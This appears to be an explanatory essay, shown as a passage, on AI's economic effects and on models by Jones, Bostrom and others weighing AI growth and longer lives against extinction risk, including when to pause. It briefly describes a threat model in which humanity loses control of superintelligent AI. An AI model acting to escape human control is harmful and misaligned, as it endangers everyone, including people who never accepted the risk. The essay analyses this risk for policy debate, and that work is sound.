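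A research review by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, also finds some sign of weaker demand for young white-collar workers. Brookings calls such early findings weak signals. Companies had hired too many people after the pandemic, and remote work, tariffs and changes in immigration could also have affected hiring.

Call centres should show the effect of AI early, since chatbots can do much of the work. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry is still growing, although many people feared it would be among the first industries AI would harm. It employed about 1.9 million people in 2025.

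Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, reports that staff numbers rose by 4% to 1.68 million, according to the country's contact-centre association. The association has an interest in reporting good news, but AI may be helping the industry to grow. Fortune (2026) quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who thinks AI makes it easier to trade labour across borders by reducing language barriers. An earlier AI translation tool raised international exports on eBay by 17.5%.

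The growth may not last. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) finds that the industry's export revenue is still rising but its job growth is slowing. The Straits Times describes entry-level jobs as the main difficulty, which resembles the American evidence on young workers.

### Why the average is not enough

Suppose ten people earn $50,000 each, and AI raises their total income by half, to $750,000. Nine of them now earn $45,000 and the tenth, who owns the machines, earns $345,000. Average income has risen by 50%, but nine of the ten people are poorer.

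Whether this counts as progress depends on how much extra money is worth to the rich. If a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich (a risk aversion coefficient, γ, of 1), the owner's gain outweighs the other nine people's losses. If it is worth a quarter as much (γ = 2), their losses outweigh the owner's gain. A calculation based on average income would leave out these losses in both cases.

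The owner could give the other nine $5,000 each, restoring their old incomes, and still have $300,000. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource whose returns everyone shares. Rich countries redistribute a good deal at home, but in 2024 they gave only about a third of 1% of their national income in foreign aid. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) propose ways for rich countries to protect themselves against a fall in the value of human expertise, but acknowledge that not every country could do the same.

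An AI catastrophe could kill people in every country, including those with no claim on the profits. A call-centre worker in Manila could lose a job to AI and face the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in California. Showing that AI would make the world richer overall isn't enough to justify that risk to the worker.

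## How much risk of catastrophe would the benefits justify?

Even if everyone shared equally in the gains from AI, people would still have to decide how large a risk of extinction to accept for them. Charles Jones has turned this choice into a calculation. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) describes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe. People could misuse it, for example by having a data centre full of expert AI biochemists design a virus ten times deadlier than smallpox. They could also lose control of it. Jones compares building a superintelligence to learning that an alien spaceship is on its way to Earth, and quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "How do we have power over entities more powerful than us, forever?"

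Weak links delay the benefits of AI, but they could bring the harm from misuse sooner, because an attacker can do enormous damage by breaking a single link. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones gives the examples of hacking the financial system or a virology lab.

### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The table shows the median answers from FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Rapid progress means AI matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Slow progress means it is still only a capable assistant by then.

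| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI researchers have given similar or higher figures for something worse. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Only 15% of those invited took part, so people who worry about AI could be overrepresented. But Katja Grace, who led the survey, reports in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that researchers who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for extinction and how much for disempowerment.

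Small changes in a question can also change the answer enormously. AI Impacts describes an experiment in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then gave the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those given as percentages. Grace notes that researchers have observed this effect only once and that it may not apply to the survey, since someone who means one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%.

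A good forecasting record doesn't show whom to believe either. In 2022 FRI held a tournament for 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people who have predicted other events unusually well. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and the experts on AI put it at 12% (Hadshar, with FRI). Four months of discussion changed neither side's views much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

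Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, people who did well on them were no more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI, on average giving the progress it made on four benchmarks a 9.7% and a 24.6% chance, respectively.

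Jones's calculation is about extinction, which both groups thought AI was much less likely to cause than a catastrophe that killed 10% of people. They put the chance of extinction at 0.38% and 3%, about a fifth to a quarter of their figures for catastrophe.

### A year of growth against a year of life

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with a society that can switch AI on for as many years as it likes. While AI is on, consumption grows at a rate g, but each year brings a probability δ that everyone dies. After T years, society switches AI off and consumption stays where it is. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. The value of running AI for T years is then:

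expected welfare = e^(−δT) × u(c₀·e^(gT)) × N/ρ

The first term is the chance of surviving. The second is the utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets each year once consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀·e^(gT). N is the number of people and ρ is the discount rate. Neither affects the best choice of T, because both scale the gains and losses equally.

One more year of AI costs each person a probability δ of losing u(c), the value of being alive. It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g·c·u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one extra dollar. Running AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the loss, which means:

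u(c) / (c·u′(c)) < g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it from the value of a statistical life. If the remaining 40 years of a typical 40-year-old American are worth $10 million, one year is worth $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

Suppose the growth from AI, g, is 10% and the risk of catastrophe, δ, is 1%. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, a 1% chance of losing it is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. Growth adds 10%, so society should switch AI on. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less need for extra money, so the value of a year of life rises relative to consumption. Society should stop when that value reaches ten years of consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain from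 growth.

How soon that happens depends on the risk aversion coefficient, γ, because extra money loses its value faster when γ is higher. In the table, c is consumption as a multiple of today's and log is the natural logarithm.

| γ | Value of a year of life | Consumption when it reaches 10 | Years of AI | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
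| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

With γ = 1, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, roughly the gap between the United States and the poorest countries. With γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, it should never start, whatever the value of γ, because the first year's risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, while growth adds 10%.

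Jones says he made up both values of δ for illustration. Nobody can measure the yearly risk accurately enough to distinguish 1% from 2%, yet with γ = 1, the optimal choice in his model is to use AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% and not to use it at all if the risk is 2%.

When γ = 2, faster growth barely raises the risk of extinction that society should accept. If AI raised growth to 30% a year at the same 1% annual risk, society should run it until a year of life was worth 30 years of consumption. That would take five years, make people 4.4 times richer and bring a 4.8% risk of extinction.

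### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

If γ is above one, more money can add only a limited amount to the lives of people who are already rich. With γ = 2, Jones's utility function is u = 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's average. Someone at today's average has a utility of 6. Doubling their consumption raises it to 6.5, and multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9, but no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Death has a utility of zero, so this person could gain at most 1 from greater wealth but would lose 6 by dying.

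The next table applies the same functions to a single gamble. It shows the highest risk of death worth accepting for an immediate and permanent rise in consumption, if the alternative is to stay at today's level.

| Consumption after the gamble | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 55 times | 40% | 14% | 8% |
| Infinite | Anything short of certain death | 14% | 8% |

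With γ = 1, utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption is worth any risk except certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists prefer values of γ above 1. With γ = 2, a person who would accept a 13% risk to become ten times richer should accept hardly any more risk to become infinitely rich.

### Longer lives justify more risk

In Jones's second model, society makes one permanent choice. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year. With AI, it grows faster forever, but there is a one-time chance that everyone dies immediately. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, the welfare of a society that survives is proportional to:

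7/(r + m) − 1/(r + m + g)

Here m is the yearly death rate and r is the discount rate minus the birth rate. Jones sets both at 1%. The first part is what life would be worth if everyone were infinitely rich, and the second subtracts what people lose by having less.

Without AI, welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. With AI and 10% growth, it is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 342. AI is worth the risk if the chance of survival multiplied by 342 exceeds 325, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Infinite consumption would remove the second term and raise welfare to 350, but the highest acceptable risk would still be only 7.1%.

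AI can do much more for welfare by reducing the death rate, m. If m falls from 1% to 0.5%, the first part rises from 350 to 467. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do.

| Highest acceptable risk | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
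|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The large effect of halving the death rate comes from an unrealistic assumption about ageing. In the model, people face the same risk of death at every age, so halving it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. But a real person's risk rises steeply with age, so halving it would add only about seven years. If AI raised life expectancy in the model from 100 to 107, the highest acceptable risk at γ = 2 would be about 8%, compared with 29% if life expectancy doubled.

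The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* expect much less than that. Their median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 is 95 years if AI progresses rapidly and 85 if it progresses slowly. With rapid progress, they expect rich economies to grow by 5% in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more.

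In Jones's second model with γ = 2, growth of 5% instead of 2% would justify a risk of about 3%. Adding the ten extra years of life raises this to about 9%. Both figures are too high, because the benefits begin immediately in the model, while the experts expect them decades from now.

Rapid progress raises the experts' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 from 2% to 10%. If extinction makes up a fifth to a quarter of those eight extra points, as in the 2022 tournament, the added risk of extinction is between 1.4% and 2%. AI would then be worth it by these cutoffs, though this ignores catastrophes that kill many people but not everyone. A risk of 5% to 10%, the AI researchers' estimate, is too high to justify for growth alone, and roughly at the limit if people also live longer. With γ = 2, the answer depends on whose estimate is right.

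### Caring more about the future

In Jones's model, if AI only makes people richer, those who give more weight to future generations accept less risk, because extinction would prevent those lives. When he lowers r from 1% to −0.45%, the highest risk worth accepting for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2. The rate r can be negative because births add people faster than discounting reduces their weight. If r + m fell to zero, no risk would be acceptable.

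But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the highest acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. In the formula, r + m is now 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. Dividing 7 by these numbers gives about 1,270 and 14,000, so the future with AI is worth about eleven times as much, and even a one-in-ten chance of reaching it seems better than a safe future without AI.

Much of this gain comes from extra people, because the birth rate stays the same and a lower death rate makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. Jones therefore tries a version in which a fixed number of people are born each year and live twice as long. In that version, the highest acceptable risk with no discounting is 50%.

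Tom Houlden (2024), in a forum post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, summarises another draft of Jones's paper, in which people discount their own later years at 1% a year, however much weight society gives to later generations. Doubling a 100-year life then raises its discounted length by only a third, from 50 years to 67. In this draft, the highest risk worth taking for infinite wealth and doubled lives is about 25%. The 91% figure is a poor guide to what someone who cares about the future should accept, because it depends on a growing population and a discount rate close to zero for people's own lives.

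People alive today might still accept large risks for the sake of longer lives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers only existing people and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

### What is the right value of γ?

Most estimates of γ lie between one and two, the range in which its value matters most. In 2006 the economist Raj Chetty used 33 studies of how people change their working hours when their pay changes, and found a mean estimate of about one. He concluded that the evidence was hard to reconcile with values above two. In 2008 Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell compared income and happiness in surveys from more than 50 countries and estimated γ at about 1.3. The baseline in Jones's 2025 paper is two.

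With 10% growth and no change in death rates, the highest acceptable risk in the second model is about 35% at γ = 1, 10% at γ = 1.5 and 5% at γ = 2. We therefore can't determine from the evidence whether a 20% chance of extinction would be worth accepting. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports the same sensitivity to γ in a different model. It regards values of γ above one as realistic, and finds that at those values society should avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it is almost completely safe.

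These studies also measure how people respond to ordinary differences in income, while Jones's calculation uses γ to value a 55-fold rise, for which nobody has data. Houlden mentions the economist Philip Trammell's argument that the limit on utility may itself rise as people invent new things. A king in the year 1000 could not buy antibiotics at any price. If AI brings products that people would value as much as antibiotics, a γ estimated from today's goods understates how useful wealth would be.

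These models also use a single number to represent both how much people dislike gambling and how much less an extra dollar is worth to them when they are richer. Someone could care a lot about one and little about the other, but *The Economics of p(doom)* acknowledges that its framework can't separate them.

### From small risks to extinction

The value of a statistical life is estimated from people's choices about tiny risks. If people valued larger risks at the same rate, they would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. Jones notes that this is more than a year's output per person in the United States, about $85,000, and uses this comparison to argue for much more spending on AI safety.

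Jones's models partly avoid the extrapolation problem, because they use the $10 million only to find the value of life today. But they still weigh a risk of death in proportion to its probability, so a one-in-three chance counts as about 33,000 times as bad as a 1-in-100,000 chance. Yet many people who accept a slightly dangerous job for higher pay would refuse to play Russian roulette for any amount of money.

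Even the starting value of six is uncertain enough to change the results. Jones's 2025 paper uses a newer figure for average consumption, $56,000. If a life is still worth $10 million, a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption instead of six. A 2% yearly risk is then as bad as losing 9% of consumption, which is less than the 10% that AI adds, so society should use AI rather than never start it. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $13.2 million for 2023. That figure brings the ratio back to about six, which again makes the risk too high to start AI.

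Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain deaths of 10% of people. Each person's chance of dying is 10% in both cases. But if only 10% of people died, the survivors could still raise children and continue whatever they cared about. Jones says that many people consider extinction worse for this reason, and that counting it as worse would justify less risk. If extinction were twice as bad as his model assumes, the highest acceptable risk for 10% growth at γ = 2 would fall from 4.9% to 2.5%.

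### One decision for eight billion people

In both models, a single planner decides for everyone, and everyone is equally rich. Real people differ in wealth, so they would disagree about how much risk to accept. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone with half the average American's consumption and 13 years to someone with twice the average. The poorer person should accept AI at any yearly risk up to 4%, while the richer one should refuse anything above 0.8%.

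Jones infers that poor countries might be willing to take more risk than rich ones, but his formula gives implausible results for the very poor. With γ = 2, it assigns a negative value to a year of life when annual consumption is below about $5,700. Billions of people live on less than that, and they plainly don't regard their lives as worse than death. The model's numbers describe average Americans, so we can't use them to decide what risk the rest of the world should bear.

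Poor countries may also have less to gain. FRI's experts expect rapid AI progress to more than double growth in rich economies, but to leave growth in developing ones close to the 6% a year they averaged in the 2000s.

The people who now make these decisions may not have typical views about risk. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones says that entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. A founder who would take a one-in-three chance of dying for a 55-fold gain may be acting reasonably on their own behalf, but extinction would also kill people who would have refused that gamble.

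### What if society could wait?

In Jones's first model, consumption stops growing when AI is off. This overstates AI's benefits, because economies would keep growing without it. Houlden adds 2% annual growth before and after the years of AI. With γ just above one, 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly risk, the optimal number of years to run AI falls from 37 to 15. With γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2%, the benefit of a first year of AI is only about 60% of the expected loss from its risk, so society should not start at all.

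Houlden also considers a pause to make AI safer before society uses it. In his example, the pause lasts six months and lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, and the AI would raise growth to 30% a year. The pause helps only if γ is low and either the discount rate is also low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. At best, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%. In the other cases, the harm from delay outweighs the benefit of extra safety, and the pause lowers that value by around 0.4%.

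He then lets society choose how long to wait, assuming that each year of pausing lowers the remaining risk by 10% or 20%. One of the best pauses he found lasts five years and reduces the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%. Another lasts 13 years and reduces it to 0.27%. In his original results, pausing seemed worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low.

In August 2025 Houlden added a correction to these last results. His program had looked for a pause that was better than slightly shorter or longer ones, so it missed better pause lengths further away. With the corrected code, pausing is also best in some cases where the original table showed no pause. A short pause can make people worse off even when a much longer one would make them better off, because waiting does harm immediately while the risk takes years to fall.

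The corrected results still depend on Houlden's assumptions about how quickly a pause makes AI safer. He warns that waiting alone is unlikely to reduce the risk, because someone has to do the safety research. His model also leaves out what society might learn during a pause about how dangerous AI is, which could be a reason to wait even if the risk itself did not fall.

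## Does delaying AI cost more lives than it saves?

Waiting for safer AI leads to more deaths if the AI would have cured people who die in the meantime. Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. If AI could prevent all of these deaths, 62 million people would die because of a year's delay. But extinction would kill more than 8 billion people, so a year's delay would save as many lives on average if it lowered the probability of extinction by 0.75 percentage points. If the risk is 5%, safety researchers would have to cut it by about 15% in that year, to about 4.25%, for the delay to save as many lives as it loses.

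Bostrom compares humanity without superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will soon die without surgery. He thinks people who compare superintelligence to Russian roulette forget the deaths that happen without it, since someone who refuses to play roulette goes home healthy.

His paper takes a person-affecting view, which judges a choice only by its effects on people who already exist. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills everyone alive, but the loss of all later generations doesn't count.

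### Forty years or 1,400

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

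This holds for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. The limit depends on how much longer people would live and how good those years would be. The table gives the highest risk at which launching still increases a person's expected years of life, or expected quality-adjusted years in the last column.

| Years left if AI succeeds | Highest risk | Highest risk if life is also twice as good |
|---|---|---|
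| 50 | 20% | 60% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% |
| 80 | 50% | 75% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |

Jones's cutoffs were lower because his models extended lives much less and discounted the future. Discounting alone, at 3% a year, lowers the 97% limit to 44%. At that rate, a 1,400-year life is worth less than twice as much as a 40-year one, because the later centuries count for almost nothing.

### How long is it worth waiting?

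These limits apply if the only options are to launch AI now or never launch it. We could also wait until it is safer to launch, but some people might die before they could benefit.

A simplified version of Bostrom's model shows how the best wait depends on the speed of safety research. Suppose a fraction m of people die each year, and the risk of catastrophe, p, falls at a rate k. Suppose also that success brings such long lives that the years before launch hardly matter. Each extra year of waiting raises the chance of success by about k × p. But it also means that a fraction m of people die who would have had a 1 − p chance of a very long life. Waiting pays as long as:

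k × p > m × (1 − p)

Rearranged, this means that people should wait until the risk has fallen to m/(m + k). The table uses a starting risk of 50% and m = 2.5%, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life.

| Rate at which risk falls (k) | Launch when risk reaches | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | None, since risk is already lower |
| 5% | 33% | 8 years |
| 10% | 20% | 9 years |
| 100% | 2.4% | 3 years |

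A long wait is not worthwhile if safety research is slow, because it achieves too little to justify the deaths during the delay, or if research is fast, because the work is soon done. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is never much longer than nine years, whatever the speed of safety research (k). With a starting risk of 5%, waiting is worthwhile only if k is above 47.5%.

Bostrom's full model, which also counts the years before launch and the deaths that would still occur afterwards, gives the same pattern. If the starting risk is low, it is usually best to launch at once, or after a couple of months if safety improves exceptionally fast. Most of the other optimal waits are shorter than ten years, and very long ones are best only when the starting risk is very high and safety improves slowly. If catastrophe is almost certain and safety never improves, it is best never to launch.

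He then adds discounting, better lives after AI, and the declining value of extra years as lives get longer. The next table applies his formulas to a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9 years | 32% |
| 3% discount rate | 15 years | 23% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after AI | 6 years | 37% |
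| The same, but doubling a lifespan makes it worth only 67% more | 9 years | 32% |

Discounting usually lengthens the best wait because it reduces the value of living for centuries. But if life after AI were ten times as good, the 3% discount rate would shorten the best wait from about eight years to five months, because impatient people would want the better life to start soon.

All of these waits are probably too short, because the model overstates how many people would die while waiting. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies about 0.75%. The actual rate is lower because deaths are concentrated in old age and the average person alive today is young. With m = 0.75% and k = 10%, the simplified formula gives a wait of 20 years instead of nine. The answer lies between the two, because the death rate among people alive today will rise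 as they age.

### Hurry first, then pause

Bostrom doubts that safety research would progress at a constant rate. Until AI that matches human abilities exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have such a system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He therefore assumes very rapid safety progress for the first weeks or months after that point, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

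With these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years between building the system and deploying it widely. In some cases it is also better to build the system sooner than companies otherwise would, to reach the period of rapid safety progress. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

A pause could also reveal how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, nobody knows whether the starting risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Researchers run a new test every time they cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four tests out of five. Repeated tests can therefore identify the worst systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best policy is to launch sooner after passes and later after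 failures, which helps only if the people in charge act on the results.

Bostrom chose the speeds of safety progress himself, without measurements. His plan also requires that researchers can study the system safely before deployment and that its owner is willing to pause. He notes that the leading companies are at most a few months ahead of their rivals, so a company that paused alone could soon lose its lead.

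He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might see it as pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Development could move to military projects or less careful countries. Better chips and algorithms could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities once it ended. A temporary pause could become permanent.

### Whose lives?

The best time to launch depends on how long a person can expect to live without AI. In the simplified model, if the starting risk is 50% and k is 10%, someone with ten years left should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait more than 12 years. Poor and ill people also have less to lose and more to gain, so Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch.

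One reply is that about 70 years make a full life, and that dying sooner is much worse than missing a few extra centuries. This view would favour the young and a later launch. Bostrom suspects that people undervalue extra years because they associate old age with illness and loneliness, which AI might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

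### When future generations count

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) reached almost the opposite conclusion by counting everyone who might ever live. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars, and that each could support 10 billion people. By this estimate, every second of delay in settling it would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives.

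Bostrom still concluded that people who want to maximise total wellbeing should care about safety far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and realistic delays last years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, so raising the chance of having that future by one percentage point would make up for the delay.

The two papers are consistent with each other. In 2003 Bostrom already wrote that someone who counts only existing people should emphasize speed more, because those people may die of old age before the benefits arrive.

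Even someone who counts future generations has a reason not to delay AI forever, because a war or pandemic could end humanity first. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighed this danger against the risk of launching AI and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Binder also warned that people who cared mainly about their own survival would accept a higher risk.

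The simplified formula can represent both views. For existing people, m is the yearly chance of dying, and for humanity's whole future, it is the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI. The table assumes that this extinction chance is 0.1%, that safe AI would remove it, and that k is 10%.

| Starting risk from AI | Best wait for existing people | Best wait for humanity's future |
|---|---|---|
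| 50% | 9 years, until risk is 20% | 39 years, until risk is 1% |
| 5% | None | 16 years, until risk is 1% |

People who agree on every fact about AI could therefore disagree by decades about when to launch it.

### Objections to the surgery comparison

Most people fall between these views. They care more about living people than about distant generations, but they don't want humanity to end. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out his concern for future generations.

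Bostrom considers people's concern for their families. Parents might accept a later launch for their children's sake, but people also want their own parents to live long enough to benefit. He thinks these effects roughly cancel out. This leaves out people not yet born, but he replies that governments spend much more on their current citizens than on people who might live centuries from now. He doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct, but thinks it could be one part of a more plausible moral view.

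Even a modest concern for humanity's survival makes the best delay much longer. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, existing people do best by waiting nine years and launching when the risk is 32%. Waiting 22 years would lower their life expectancy by about 10% but halve the risk to 16%, so someone willing to make that sacrifice for later generations would wait more than twice as long.

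A second objection is that successful AI may not lead to very long lives, since no drug is yet known to slow human ageing. If it raised remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the best wait in the same example would be 30 years instead of nine. Any treatment might also reach only some people. If one person in ten lived another 1,400 years and the others gained nothing, average remaining life would still rise to 176 years. Launching would then raise the average at any risk below 77%, although nine people in ten would face that risk for no benefit.

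Ordinary medicine could also make waiting safer. If it cut the yearly death rate from 2.5% to 0.25%, the best wait in the simplified model with k = 10% would rise from nine to 30 years. Bostrom agrees that a treatment for ageing could justify waiting decades, and that weaker AI might help find one. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is, so readers can't tell how much it should change his main results.

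Surgeons also need their patients' consent. A patient who accepts an operation risks only their own life, but launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. Häggström considers it unreasonable to require everyone's agreement, since one person could then block the launch. He asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and calls Bostrom's silence about consent "shockingly elitist".

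Bostrom can't answer this objection with his calculations, because operating on a patient without permission can be wrong even when the operation is in the patient's interest. A majority vote would answer it only partly, since the minority would still face the risk. So would young children, who couldn't vote and who, on Bostrom's account, have the most reason to wait.

Häggström worries most that policymakers will take the paper literally. He points out that in some of Bostrom's cases, the best choice is to launch immediately at a 95% risk of catastrophe, because safety research makes almost no progress and waiting would achieve nothing. He also thinks that considering only existing people serves as a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom present an argument for speed without taking responsibility for it.

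Bostrom replies that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The figure is only the highest risk at which launching would still raise life expectancy under his simplest assumptions, and his later models include some of the factors it leaves out. He also says the paper doesn't support any particular policy by itself. But he ends it by advising a quick move towards human-level AI, and readers will remember that advice more easily than its conditions.

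A footnote in the paper gives another reason to distrust the 97% figure. Bostrom writes that the risk could also stand for the expected share of people who die. His simplest model, like Jones's models, therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people, with the survivors in Bostrom's model living for 1,400 years. Few people would agree to those certain deaths. Bostrom replies that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that a lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives, but his model leaves out the values behind both replies.

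### Could faster growth make extinction less likely?

People who care about future generations would also have a reason to hurry if progress made humanity safer overall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that progress often does.

They start with dangers that come from technology that already exists, such as nuclear weapons. Each year carries some chance of catastrophe, and humanity's chance of surviving is:

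chance of survival = e^(−sum of the yearly risks)

Suppose the world has to pass through a dangerous period that would last 50 years at today's pace of technological progress, with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year. The chance of catastrophe over the whole period would be 9.5%. If technology advanced twice as fast, the period would last 25 years and the chance would fall to 4.9%. If technology stopped advancing, the danger would never end, and catastrophe would eventually become almost certain.

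Faster progress helps in this way only if the world later becomes safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it might, because people become more willing to pay for safety as they get richer, as in Jones's models. Risk would first rise as new technology arrived, then fall as societies spent more on preventing disasters. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some find a similar pattern in pollution.

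In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ, the risk aversion coefficient, is above one. Otherwise people always value extra consumption too highly to spend enough on safety. A high γ therefore supports caution in Jones's models but optimism about growth in this one.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner work through an example with γ = 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a current risk of 0.1% a year. In this example, the yearly risk peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, which is small compared with most estimates of the risk from AI. If the jump itself added a 1.1% chance of extinction, that would cancel the gain.

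Much of the danger from AI may come from building and deploying new systems. If each new system carries a fixed risk, developing the same systems sooner doesn't change the total risk, while a permanent stop avoids the risks from later systems. If developing several at once makes each more dangerous, speed can increase the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that, with good policy, speed can sometimes reduce the total risk instead, because one safety measure may cover many experiments. Monitoring sewage for new viruses, for example, protects against accidents at every laboratory. But each laboratory also needs its own safety equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that other plausible models would give different results.

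The abstract of a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, takes this as a case against slowing down and tells executives that risk "is outrun". But the safest growth rate could be above zero and still be lower than today's. According to a passage 2PM quotes from the paper, faster growth increases the risk from new technology if that risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments.

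The hopeful result also depends on governments responding well. *Summary*, a forum digest of the philosopher David Thorstad's work, describes his objection to a 2020 version, in which risk came from consumption. He thinks the worst risks come from technology, so richer people could not avoid them just by consuming less. In the 2024 version, technology itself creates risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his objection.

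Rivalry between countries is harder to deal with. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about a 2019 draft, argued that even rich countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that severe, lasting policy failure could make slower progress safer.

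Their result is also about speeding up all technology together, including safety technology. In one of their examples, dangerous technology accelerates while safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, and the acceleration makes catastrophe certain in a world that otherwise had a good chance of lasting. Safety also improves on a fixed timetable in Bostrom's basic model, which is why waiting reduces risk there. If a company builds more powerful AI sooner and safety research doesn't speed up to match, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for faster growth doesn't apply.

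## Can the risk be lowered without giving up the gains?

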